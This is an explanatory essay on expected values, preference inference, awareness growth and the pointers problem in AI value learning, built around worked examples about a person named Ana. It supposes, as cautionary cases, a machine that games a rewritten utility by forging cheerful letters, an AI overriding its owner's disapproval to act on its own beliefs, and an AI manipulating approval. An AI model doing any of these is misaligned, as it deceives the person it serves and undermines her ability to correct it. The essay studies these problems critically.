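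A simpler remedy is to gather separate evidence about belief. Joyce (1999) proves a version of Bolker's theorem that starts from an agent's beliefs and preferences, both under a supposition. In our example, it might be enough to ask Ana whether her sister is more likely than not to stay and be happy. If she thinks so, the doubtful reading is wrong. Given her full ranking and her exact probability for A, a machine could calculate c and hence all her other probabilities. But it would have to rely on her answer, and people are often poor at reporting probabilities.

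### What behaviour leaves open

Most AI systems would have to infer a person's preferences from her choices, which reveal less than a complete ranking of events. A commenter on Wentworth's post showed that we can rewrite any utility function over things she can't observe as one over her observations and actions, without changing what she does. The new function is the expected value of the original, given what she observes and does.

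When Ana chose between hiring a doctor for her sister and hiring a forger, she cared about her sister's happiness, which she couldn't observe. Suppose that if she hires the doctor, the letters are cheerful exactly when her sister is happy. The rewritten utility is then 1 for "doctor hired, cheerful letters", 0 for "doctor hired, gloomy letters" and 0.3 for "forger hired, cheerful letters". The doctor scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the forger scores 0.3, the same as before, so Ana makes the same choice.

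A machine that took the rewritten function as its goal could hire the doctor and then forge the letters. This would guarantee the outcome "doctor hired, cheerful letters", which has the top score of 1. The chance that Ana's sister is happy would still be 0.8. Ana's past choices give the machine no reason to think she would object, because nobody had ever offered her this combination.

Wentworth adds that a person's choices cannot show how much she values things that her choices don't affect. Even a perfect reasoner may care about the happiness of someone she will never meet, and behave exactly as she would if she didn't.

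Real people also make mistakes, so their behaviour fits many more interpretations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. They ask whether a machine that already knew exactly what she would do in every situation could work out what she wants.

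Ana's behaviour can't reveal her reward function without further assumptions, because every reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. If Ana always chooses a dry picnic, she may like dry picnics and choose well, or hate them and always choose the worst option. She may also want nothing and act as she does for no reason.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

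- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and maximises it at each step.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and minimises it at each step.

Once a program describes her behaviour, each of these explanations needs only a few more instructions, while a sensible account with plausible desires and recognisable biases needs many more. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in the sensible account, we get a program of about the same length that fits her behaviour equally well, but in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the sensible account the shortest code.

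A machine that has to infer expected values from behaviour still faces this problem. We can reverse the sign of V for every event and suppose that Ana always picks the act with the lowest value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", which it can't learn by observation alone. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and think this shows that people already share such assumptions.

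### Whether people keep the two apart

One commenter on Demski's original post argued that Jeffrey's theory poorly describes how people make judgements. When considering an action, the commenter thinks about what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be. They regard this as roughly a probability distribution combined with a utility function.

Another commenter described the opposite experience. They were deciding whether to play a video game with a friend, do some work or practise the piano. When they learned more about an option, such as that the game would bore the friend, they felt they were picturing a different event rather than valuing the same event differently. They could not find a second step in which they applied a utility function to what they had pictured. The first commenter replied that such changes were changes in probability.

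These introspective reports are weak evidence for either theory, because each theory can describe both reports. Demski replied that an agent using Jeffrey's theory can also divide an event into cases and estimate how likely and how good each one is.

Commenters on *probability is real and value is complex* made a stronger objection. One doubted that we should call P a probability if we obtain it only by splitting a preference into two parts. Another preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives the laws of probability from conditions on belief before introducing utility. If a person's beliefs have their own standards and evidence, there is a fact about whether Ana is hopeful or doubtful, even if her preferences don't reveal it.

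### Whether a machine should separate them

In *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that a machine may not need to know which parts of an agent's preferences are beliefs and which are values. He gives the example of an agent devoted to love that ignores all evidence that love isn't real. We could say that the agent thinks a world without love is extremely improbable, or that it doesn't care what happens in such a world. Its choices would be the same either way, so he doubts that its utility function represents what it wants separately from what it believes.

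He proposes that the machine choose the policy the person would expect to be best. For each action, the machine estimates her expected value for the event "the machine takes this action when it has this evidence", and picks the action with the highest value. This choice depends only on her ranking of events, so it is the same under the hopeful and doubtful readings.

We can check this with Ana's sister. Suppose that learning about the island's records would lower the doubtful Ana's probability that her sister will be happy if she stays from 0.6 to 0.2. This divides the odds by six. The same evidence would lower the hopeful Ana's probability from 0.82 to 0.43, and her value for staying would be

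0.43 × 0.67 + 0.57 × (−2) = −0.86.

This is better than −1.33 for coming home, so on either reading the machine should advise Ana's sister to stay. The machine avoids the ambiguity by updating Ana's beliefs instead of replacing them. The drawback is that if Ana really is hopeful, the machine acts as though her sister's chance were 0.43, even if it has good reason to think the chance is 0.2.

On this point, a commenter argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove. Demski replied that it depends on how much the owner trusts the AI about lotteries. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and the prize is £1,000. If Ana thinks the AI is right 99 per cent of the time when it is sure of a number, she expects to gain £989 by letting it buy the ticket. If she thinks it does no better than chance, she expects a loss, and Demski sees no reason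 for her to want an AI that ignores her doubts.

He also imagines a plan that an AI considers excellent and people consider disastrous, with no time to find out who is right. An AI that combined human values with its own beliefs would go ahead, but one that followed his proposal would not, because people wouldn't want it to. His proposal therefore helps if the AI is mistaken, but prevents a good plan if the AI is right and can't persuade anyone. The commenter said that an AI with perfect knowledge of the world and of human utilities would be good enough, even if nobody had reason to trust it. Another commenter suggested a compromise, in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when the two methods disagree too much.

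Demski accepts that human beliefs are often poor, but points out that people can learn and defer to methods they trust more than themselves. An AI could use such a method on their behalf. The first commenter worries that an AI might explain its plans to win approval, and so end up pursuing preferences that it could manipulate.

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought that whether an AI should use its own probabilities or the person's depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective about possible worlds, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the right ones. But perhaps it should use the person's probabilities if they measure how much she cares about each world.

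A similar dispute arises when a machine serves several people. Broome considers social preferences that are coherent and rank one option above another whenever everyone does. In theories like Savage's, such preferences can exist only if everyone agrees about probabilities, which people rarely do. Some economists therefore count only people's preferences about final outcomes and ignore their beliefs about how likely those outcomes are. Broome once argued for this approach, but thinks his example of the swim raises the strong objection that preferences about outcomes may depend on beliefs too.

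Demski's proposal has a similar difficulty with a single person. Ana's probabilities are unlikely to be fully consistent, so a machine that acts on her beliefs must first decide which of them to treat as mistakes. Demski acknowledges that value learning has the same kind of problem with her utilities.

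## Expected values when an agent's concepts change

So far Ana has always had the concepts she needed. She could misjudge how likely an event was, but she could think about it. But people learn new concepts and give up old ones, and then they have to extend or restate any values they expressed in the old terms.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) starts from a weather example that the philosopher Richard Bradley uses to illustrate two kinds of change. Someone thinks that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If it occurs to her that the air might be humid or not, each of the eight splits in two, which is called refinement. If it occurs to her that tomorrow might be misty, and mist is none of the four kinds of weather, she has to add hot mist and cold mist as new possibilities, which is called expansion.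 A third kind of change, replacement, happens when someone drops a concept, for example when she stops believing in ghosts.

### Splitting an event

Suppose Ana gives "I am well next month" a value of 10, on a scale where still being ill is 0. A doctor then tells her that only half of the patients who feel well after a month have recovered. The other half are merely sedated, and the illness continues unnoticed. The averaging rule requires

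0.5 × V(recovered) + 0.5 × V(merely sedated) = V(well).

If V(well) stays at 10, Ana can value both new events at 10, which would suit someone who only wants to be free of pain, or she can value recovery at 20 and sedation at 0, which would suit someone who wants to be cured. Many other pairs, such as 12 and 8, also fit, because the rule gives one equation for two unknown values. Ana also needed the doctor to supply the probabilities in that equation.

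The rule doesn't require V(well) to stay at 10, because it only constrains numbers that Ana holds at the same time. She might say that she always had recovery in mind when she thought about being well, so recovery is worth 10. If sedation is worth 0, being well is now worth 5. The new numbers are as coherent as the old ones, but they can lead to a different choice. For example, she might be offered another drug that would certainly cure her but leave her with a permanent cough, an outcome she values at 7. She should refuse it if being well is worth 10 and take it if being well is worth 5.

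Bradley would keep the 10. He argues that finding our categories too coarse gives us no reason to change our attitudes to those categories. This is a rule about how attitudes should change over time, so it needs its own defence. The rule for learning that an event is true can't replace it, because that rule uses values Ana already has, and she had never thought about being merely sedated.

Expected values do have a practical advantage here. If "well" is an outcome in a utility function, splitting it replaces it with two others, so the function needs a new domain. In Jeffrey's theory, "well" stays in the algebra beside its parts. Ana can keep using the 10 until she has decided what the parts are worth, although the 10 doesn't determine what they are worth.

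### Adding a possibility

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the best-known account of how beliefs should change when someone discovers new possibilities. One of its examples is Columbus, who could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not discovering a continent unknown to Europeans.

They define a state as a list of the consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence makes 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new, which is an expansion. Discovering a third act makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and splits each of the original four in two, which is a refinement. The invention of sound recording was a discovery of the second kind, because it let people preserve sounds they would previously have lost.

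When an agent gets ordinary evidence, she rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, an agent who becomes aware of new possibilities instead scales down the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

In the picnic example, Ana gave dry weather a probability of 0.6 and rain 0.4. She valued a dry picnic at 1, a wet one at 0, and lunch at home at 0.75. She now learns that the council sometimes closes the park to picnics for a concert. If she gives the concert a probability of 0.2, the rule reduces the probability of a dry picnic to 0.48 and of a wet one to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

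Karni and Vierø also assume "invariant risk preferences", which means that the agent's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences doesn't change. Ana therefore still values the dry picnic, the wet picnic and lunch at home at 1, 0 and 0.75. These two assumptions together preserve the expected value of every event made up of old possibilities, because the scaling factor cancels:

V(dry or wet picnic) = (0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 0) / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6.

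But going to the park may now lead to a concert as well. If the concert is worth v, then

V(going to the park) = 0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.2 × v = 0.48 + 0.2v.

Ana should go if v is above 1.35 and stay at home if it is below. The theory doesn't determine v or the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that they can't predict the probability of a new event, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. A similar reply can be made about v, since no theory of choice can determine how much Ana likes concerts. A machine acting for her would have to ask her, or guess from what it knows about her tastes.

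*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that researchers who study games between people with limited awareness implicitly assume that risk preferences stay the same as awareness grows. This isn't always plausible. Once Ana knows about the concerts, a quiet lunch at home may seem less attractive. We could protect the assumption by describing this as a new consequence, "lunch at home while missing a concert", but if we do that whenever her tastes change, the assumption rules nothing out. The paper also discusses the worry that someone may mention a new possibility for their own benefit. If we simply make room for it in our beliefs, those beliefs may not fit with the person's reasons for mentioning it.

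### Utilities that have to be revised

In Karni and Vierø's model, the agent keeps her old utilities and adds new ones. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows for more kinds of change and finds that the agent may also have to revise her old utilities. In one example, a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The planner may not have thought of a tsunami, or may not have distinguished the directions it could come from. The planner may likewise overlook some outcomes or describe them too coarsely.

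Dietrich's agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness. When her awareness changes, she rescales the probabilities of unaffected events by a common factor, much as Karni and Vierø require. She may also change the zero and unit of her utility scale for unaffected outcomes. Dietrich shows that the agent's utilities can't always be put on a single scale, so this second change isn't always just a matter of convention.

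Suppose that different drinks occur to Ana on different days, and that her utilities on each day are as follows.

| | Water | Tea | Coffee | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 2 | not considered |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | not considered | 3 |
| Wednesday | 0 | not considered | 2 | 4 |

Any two days have only two drinks in common, and we can always make the utilities of two drinks match across days by changing the zero and unit, provided that both days rank the drinks in the same order. So Ana obeys Dietrich's rule. But no single list of utilities fits all three days. Her utilities on Monday and Tuesday together imply that wine is 1.5 times as far above water as coffee is, but on Wednesday it is twice as far. A machine that learned her tastes on Monday and Tuesday would make mistakes about them on Wednesday.

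Dietrich also doesn't require a coarse outcome to have the average utility of its parts. An agent might think only about being "rich" in one situation and distinguish being "very rich" from being "moderately rich" in another. Her utility for "rich" could then be higher than her later utilities for both finer outcomes. Jeffrey's averaging rule would forbid this if she considered all three at once, but she never does. Probabilities can behave similarly. Someone may think a war between two countries is likely until they realise that one country would have to attack first and that neither is likely to.

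Dietrich calls an agent "classical" if her coarse utilities are always averages of finer ones, and he doubts that such agents are realistic. It is hard to see how someone could average over finer outcomes she hasn't thought of. This is also a reason not to assume that Ana's original 10 was an average of her values for recovery and sedation. She may have been responding to the word "well" without having a value for either outcome.

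### Which of the old numbers to keep

Mahtani objects that Karni and Vierø's rule, at least in the general form that Bradley accepts, doesn't specify which old attitudes to preserve. In her first example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between these two probabilities can't change, they must stay equal, so you must give zero probability to another tenant being the singer.

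In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson also reject the rule as a general requirement. Mahtani examines a restricted version they proposed, which preserves the ratio between two events only if the new possibility has no bearing on which of them is more likely. In the flat example, the landlord and Bob remain equally likely to be the singer, perhaps at 0.4 each, and the other tenant gets the remaining 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6, which seems right.

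But Mahtani's second example has the same structure and needs a different answer. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule allows probabilities of 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. A ticket that pays £10 for tails would then be worth £6 instead of £5, even though the new picture doesn't make tails more likely. Clearly, heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, with the 0.5 for tails divided between the two pictures. Because the original probabilities are the same in both examples, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both.

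The same problem arises for values. Before Ana spoke to the doctor, "well" and "recovered" meant the same thing to her, and both were worth 10. Once she knows about sedation, which is worth 0, she can keep "well" at 10, which makes "recovered" worth 20, or keep "recovered" at 10, which makes "well" worth 5. Her earlier values don't determine which she should choose.

Mahtani thinks the answer depends on attitudes we already have towards possibilities we haven't consciously considered. Suppose the unknown tenant shouts from the shower. A first-time visitor who thinks the flat looks like shared accommodation will be only mildly surprised, but a close friend who has often stayed there will be astonished. Neither had thought about another tenant, so Mahtani explains the difference by their existing dispositions.

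Ana's values may also depend on her dispositions. If she would have felt cheated to learn that last year's good health was only sedation, she probably attached the 10 to recovery. A machine could look for signs of this in her past behaviour, such as whether she asked what was making her feel better. However, Mahtani doesn't try to extend her explanation to radically new concepts, experiences that transform a person, or what children learn.

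In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's examples by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities, then extends her beliefs to the new set. He argues we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. In Ana's case, the first stage would include deciding whether "well" still covers people who are merely sedated. Philosophers are far from agreeing on such a theory. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew says they have a well-developed account of learning from evidence but no satisfactory account of growing awareness.

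### Allowing for what one has not thought of

People sometimes know that they are probably overlooking something. Steele and Stefánsson consider a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep having people uproot it by hand. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead. Steele and Stefánsson propose that someone who expects to discover further possibilities should include a "catch-all", an event that stands for whatever she is missing.

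Suppose that, averaged over the possibilities she has thought of, releasing the moth is worth 10 and uprooting the cactus is worth 4. She gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1, and thinks that an unforeseen event would be worth −80 on average if she releases the moth and 0 if she doesn't. Then

V(release) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−80) = 1

V(uproot) = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6.

She should uproot the cactus, even though the moth looks better in the cases she can describe. Expected values suit this calculation because "something I haven't thought of happens" can have a value without anyone describing the worlds in which it is true. But she still has to estimate the −80, perhaps from the record of similar projects. In Australia in the 1920s, the moth eradicated the cactus, but other species introduced there to control pests did serious harm.

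A catch-all also makes expansion look more like refinement. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows that we can represent an expansion by setting aside an event for what the agent doesn't yet understand and dividing it further with each discovery. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the stronger view that growing awareness is learning to make finer distinctions, and that orthodox Bayesian theory can therefore accommodate it. If that is right, the averaging rule applies to every new possibility. The conservationist could treat the −80 as the average of two equally likely possibilities, "the moth eats native plants" at −150 and everything else she is missing at −10. But other pairs of values would fit too, as they did for recovery and sedation.

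Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given, but they propose a rule for her preferences. If she expects to become more aware and expects nothing else to change, she shouldn't expect to reverse her preference between two actions. Suppose she prefers the beach to staying at home but expects to prefer home once she has thought of more possibilities. She should then be willing to pay now to keep herself from changing her mind, so that she acts on less information. They contrast her with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy because he expects to forget the sleepless nights. He also restricts his future choices, but he remembers what small children are like better now than he will later.

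The rule requires Ana to account now for the changes she can foresee. It doesn't specify how she should value a discovery she didn't foresee, and Steele and Stefánsson set aside cases in which the discovery changes her fundamental values.

### Building the outcomes from language

Utility functions don't have to start with a fixed list of outcomes either. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Blume, Easley and Halpern point out that most interesting decisions come without given states or outcomes. They treat the options as short programs, such as "if it rains, stay at home; otherwise go to the park", where the condition is a test in the agent's own language. They then construct states, outcomes, probabilities and a utility function from her preferences among these programs. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) modifies this approach by making each basic instruction a command to bring about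 what a particular sentence describes.

This gives one answer to Demski's question about what a utility function is a function of. The function's inputs are outcomes we construct from Ana's language and preferences, so she doesn't need to know about particles or describe complete worlds. The approach can also represent people who respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. For example, someone may accept an operation if the doctor says that nine in ten patients survive, but refuse it if the doctor says that one in ten dies. Jeffrey's theory treats both descriptions as the same event, so it must give them the same value.

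When Ana learns the word "sedated", she can consider new programs, such as "if I am merely sedated, change the treatment; otherwise continue". We would then have to construct her states and outcomes again from her preferences among the larger set of programs. This explains where the new utility function comes from, but it requires her to have preferences involving sedation already, and she has none when she first hears the word.

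### Translating from an old model

The approaches above either leave the value of a new concept open or take it from preferences the agent has already formed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to calculate it. For example, an agent that models the world as moving atoms may have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. If it then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An agent with goals only about its own observations could avoid this crisis, but de Blanc rejects that solution because designers want the agent to change the world, not just its observations.

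In his method, each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The agent's utility function covers only the states of the old model.

The main step is to construct a map from the new states to the old ones. The map gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

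U(new state) = the sum, over all old states, of (probability that the map gives to the old state) × U(old state).

To choose the map, de Blanc also constructs a second one in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back, it should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

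He tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His program starts from random maps and makes small improvements until it can't find any more. The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column instead uses an illustrative goal, in which the old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

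| New place | Matching old place | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if places further right are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, which seems sensible. The new utilities look like expected values, but the halves in the third row measure how well old place 2 and old place 3 each substitute for the middle place. They are not the agent's beliefs about whether the middle place is really one or the other.

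This matters when the new model includes a distinction that the person cares about. Suppose a machine's old model contains "well", worth 10, and "ill", worth 0, and its new model divides "well" into "recovered" and "merely sedated". If sedated patients report no pain and respond to the machine's actions much as recovered patients do, the best map sends both new states to "well", so both are worth 10. The averaging rule allowed that answer, but de Blanc's method selects it because the two states are similar in the machine's model, even if Ana cares a lot about the difference.

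The method can't produce the pair 20 and 0, because every new utility is an average of old ones and must lie between the lowest and highest of them. An agent that uses the method could therefore never discover something better than everything in its old model, as Ana might if she valued the concert at 2 when her best previous outcome had a utility of 1.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, and the calculations become impractical for large models. His search found several pairs of maps that it couldn't improve by small changes. The right answer isn't entirely clear from intuition, since he allows that the agent might aim for one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

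### Dropping a concept

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend Karni and Vierø's earlier theory to discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities. The extension partly covers the replacement of one concept by another, because the agent can add new events and assign false ones zero probability. It is less clear what she should do if she no longer knows how to apply the old concept.

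Ana's wish for as many trees as possible raised this problem when a botanist described a grove of aspens as a single organism. If the grove had 3,000 trunks and she gave equal weight to counting trunks and counting organisms, as in de Blanc's corridor, it would count as 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 1,500.5 trees. Nothing in her original wish supports this compromise. She has to decide whether she wanted shade, living things or something else.

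In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth uses the example of someone who cares whether ghosts are happy. Demski distinguishes three versions. In the first, the person learns that there are no ghosts, so she no longer has to worry about their happiness. "The ghosts are happy" now has probability zero, so Jeffrey's theory leaves its value undefined. Most of her other values, such as wanting to protect her family, don't depend on ghosts. Even then, one commenter pointed out, a person who lights incense for ghosts may also enjoy the smell or want to follow local custom, so learning that there are no ghosts doesn't settle whether she should stop.

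In the second version, ghosts are central to her moral outlook. She tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors, and this is how she explains why she should be honest and work hard. But she would know how to adjust if she learned that they didn't exist. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that they do, and has these values:

| | Ghosts exist | No ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| She is honest | 10 | 4 |
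| She lies | −10 | 0 |

If she learns that there are no ghosts, honesty is worth 4 and lying is worth 0. She still prefers to be honest, though less strongly. A machine given these values could continue to serve her without finding anything that corresponds to a ghost. It could do the same with a utility function that covered worlds without ghosts, so this case gives us no reason to prefer expected values.

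In the third version, she wouldn't know what to do with herself. She would eventually find new beliefs and a way to live, and a good enough model of her might predict them. But she doesn't now trust that she would react well. The 4 and the 0 might accurately predict how she would feel, but she wouldn't want a machine to treat them as her real values. Demski says she needs philosophical help to decide how to update. If she has never doubted that ghosts exist, "no ghosts" has a probability of zero, and she doesn't have numbers for the last column.

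Demski thinks a machine should learn how people believe such revisions ought to go, as well as how they actually go. People have some experience with this, since they have often valued things that turned out not to exist. But the woman in the third version explained honesty and hard work in terms of ghosts, and might have explained good reasoning that way too. She would then have to judge her new values by standards she was also revising.

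## Stating human values in an AI's own concepts

A person who revises her concepts can at least ask herself what she meant by the old ones. An AI that serves her has learned its concepts from different data and for different purposes, and it may have no concepts that match hers.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes this difficulty for an idealised person who has a model of the world and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. She observes a few of the variables in her model, such as the light that reaches her eyes. She infers the rest, which are called latent variables and include trees, cars, atoms and other people's moods. Her utility function mostly takes latent variables as inputs, just as Ana values her sister's happiness without ever observing it.

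These inputs can't be complete physical worlds, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Ana's values are about the actual state of the world, even though she can state them only in terms from her own model.

Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to a person's latent variables. He also asks for a definition of "correspond" precise enough to build into an AI's objective. He asks about functions because a concept may not match any single variable. A machine might have no variable for depression but have one for each of nine symptoms, and the closest match could then be "at least five of the nine are present". Some concepts, such as ghosts, probably have no match at all.

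Wentworth argues that without an answer, we can't define what it would mean for an AI to learn a person's values. He compares the problem to that of a program learning to imitate a text-search tool when it can't take in text. If the AI adopts Ana's model of the world, it will make her mistakes, but if it uses a better model, her utility function may have no inputs.

One commenter replied that we could find the matching variables in an advanced AI by describing our concepts to it in English. Wentworth answered that this shows only that the variables exist. An AI may understand exactly what Ana means by "happy" without being built to act on that understanding, and its designers would still need a way to pick out that concept when training the AI.

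The commenter objected that this makes the problem depend on what motivates the AI. We would need only a clear English phrase for an alien who obeys every command it understands, but we would have to find the right neurons in one whose values we could change only by brain surgery. Wentworth thought both cases raised the same problem of specifying exactly what we want, which is separate from getting the alien to act on the specification.

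### Demski's argument, step by step

Demski's case for expected values, which he makes in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and in his reply to Turner, has four steps:

1. A utility function needs a domain, so someone has to settle on a low-level description of the universe.
2. Neither people nor AI systems have settled on one.
3. Expected values need only events that the agent can think about.
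4. So an agent can hold values in whatever concepts it has learned.

A utility function needs a domain, but not necessarily a low-level one. Savage's cook needed only a handful of outcomes, and Wentworth's idealised person has a utility function over trees and moods. The utilities of such incomplete outcomes are usually already expected values, though, so a defender of utility functions who accepts these utilities has little left to disagree with Demski about.

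People haven't settled on a low-level description, but some AI systems have one. A program that plays Go, for example, has a complete description of everything that matters to its task, because the rules of the game define what a position is. A system that learns about the world from photographs or text has no such description, and this is the kind of system that would have to deal with trees and happiness.

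The third step is true of Jeffrey's theory, but "events the agent can think about" is easier to apply to a person than to a neural network. Suppose a network contains a number that rises when trees are in view. A reading of 0.6 might mean that there is probably a tree, or that there is certainly a small one. Someone has to decide which readings count as "there is a tree" before we can combine that event with others or give it a probability. Demski claims only that he finds it much easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have utility functions. He thinks something similar could even be true of neurons, though they wouldn't obey Jeffrey's axioms exactly.

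If these assumptions hold, the conclusion follows, but it concerns only the format of an agent's values. A machine can assign an expected value to each event in its own algebra without knowing any physics or sharing any of Ana's concepts. It can do so in infinitely many ways that satisfy the averaging rule, most of which have nothing to do with what Ana wants. To give the machine's values the right content, someone has to establish how its events relate to hers.

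### Depression without a concept of depression

Demski gives an example where the relation between the two sets of events is unclear. People often treat depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other, as when poor sleep makes someone withdraw from her friends and loneliness keeps her awake.

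A model that directly links each of five symptoms of depression to every other has ten links. If we add depression as a hidden variable that accounts for all the symptoms, we need only five. This is a good practical reason to use the hidden variable. But someone who takes the simpler model literally also believes in an extra fact, which could in principle be true or false whatever the symptoms are. Demski imagines people who want to get rid of depression but can't understand the more detailed model, and an AI that understands all the links but has no variable for depression.

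Let D be "Ana's sister is depressed". Ana gives D a value of −10 and its absence a value of 0. The machine knows only two patterns of symptoms. In s₁ her sister sleeps badly but sees her friends, and in s₂ she sleeps well but avoids them. It can bring about either pattern and has to choose. By the averaging rule,

V(s) = P(D given s) × (−10) + P(not-D given s) × 0.

The table gives two sets of probabilities that Ana might have.

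| Pattern | P(D given the pattern), first case | Value | P(D given the pattern), second case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁: sleeps badly, sees friends | 0.2 | −2 | 0.5 | −5 |
| s₂: sleeps well, avoids friends | 0.4 | −4 | 0.1 | −1 |

The machine should bring about s₁ in the first case and s₂ in the second. Ana values D the same in both cases, and the machine's model of sleep and friendship may also be the same. Only the probabilities that connect the machine's events to Ana's have changed, and the machine can't calculate them from a model that doesn't contain D.

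The calculation assumes that the symptoms matter to Ana only because of what they indicate about depression. If she also thinks bad sleep is worth −3 in itself, the value of s₁ in the first case falls from −2 to −5, and s₂ becomes the better choice. The calculation also assumes that a pattern is equally good evidence about D however it comes about. This may not hold, because a sleeping pill might improve her sleep without making her less depressed.

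Expected values make one part of the task easier, because a probability can connect depression to sleep and friendship without anyone having to define depression in terms of them. However, whoever supplies that probability must be able to think about D and the symptoms together. If Ana doesn't understand the symptoms and the machine has no concept of D, neither of them can supply it.

### The best available translation

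One way to connect the two models is to look for the most faithful translation between them and have the machine serve the translated values. Demski attributes this approach to Wentworth and thinks it is close to right, but has two objections.

One problem is that there may be no good translation, and even the best available one could be harmful. Suppose the machine translates each pattern as "depressed" or "not depressed", whichever is more likely. In the first case both patterns become "not depressed", so both have a value of 0 and the machine has no reason to prefer s₁. A translation that kept the probabilities would preserve Ana's preference. De Blanc's maps also use weights, but these aren't guaranteed to equal Ana's probabilities.

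Demski would prefer a machine that recognises when a translation is poor, and he wants this to follow from how its goal is defined, without a special rule.

Demski also objects that Ana has no particular reason to want a translation. She wants her sister to get better, and she may also have preferences about how a machine should handle concepts that don't match. He therefore doubts that researchers can or should find a general method for matching models and impose it from outside.

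Wentworth disagrees, and thinks such a method probably does exist, provided it can report an error when a concept corresponds to nothing, as with ghosts. He expects these errors to be fairly rare in practice if his ideas about which concepts different minds share are correct. He accepts that there is no obviously right way to handle them, and that people would need philosophical help to do so.

### Models that people trust

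Demski himself proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that those people believe track what they care about well. Ana needs to believe that the model's estimates are reliably correlated with whether her sister is depressed, but she doesn't need to understand the model.

He compares the AI to a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that has led to better drugs and therapies. Someone who couldn't follow the theory might still trust the psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed over their own. In the same way, people could look at an AI's design and record and conclude that it understands depression better than they do.

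For example, suppose the machine calculates a score from dozens of symptoms. Ana thinks that nine in ten depressed people would score high and that only one in ten others would. Before seeing the score, she puts the probability that her sister is depressed at 0.3. Then

P(D given a high score) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79

P(D given a low score) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) = 0.05.

A high score is therefore worth −7.9 to her and a low one about −0.5. The machine can now aim for a low score, which its own model represents, even though that model has no variable for depression.

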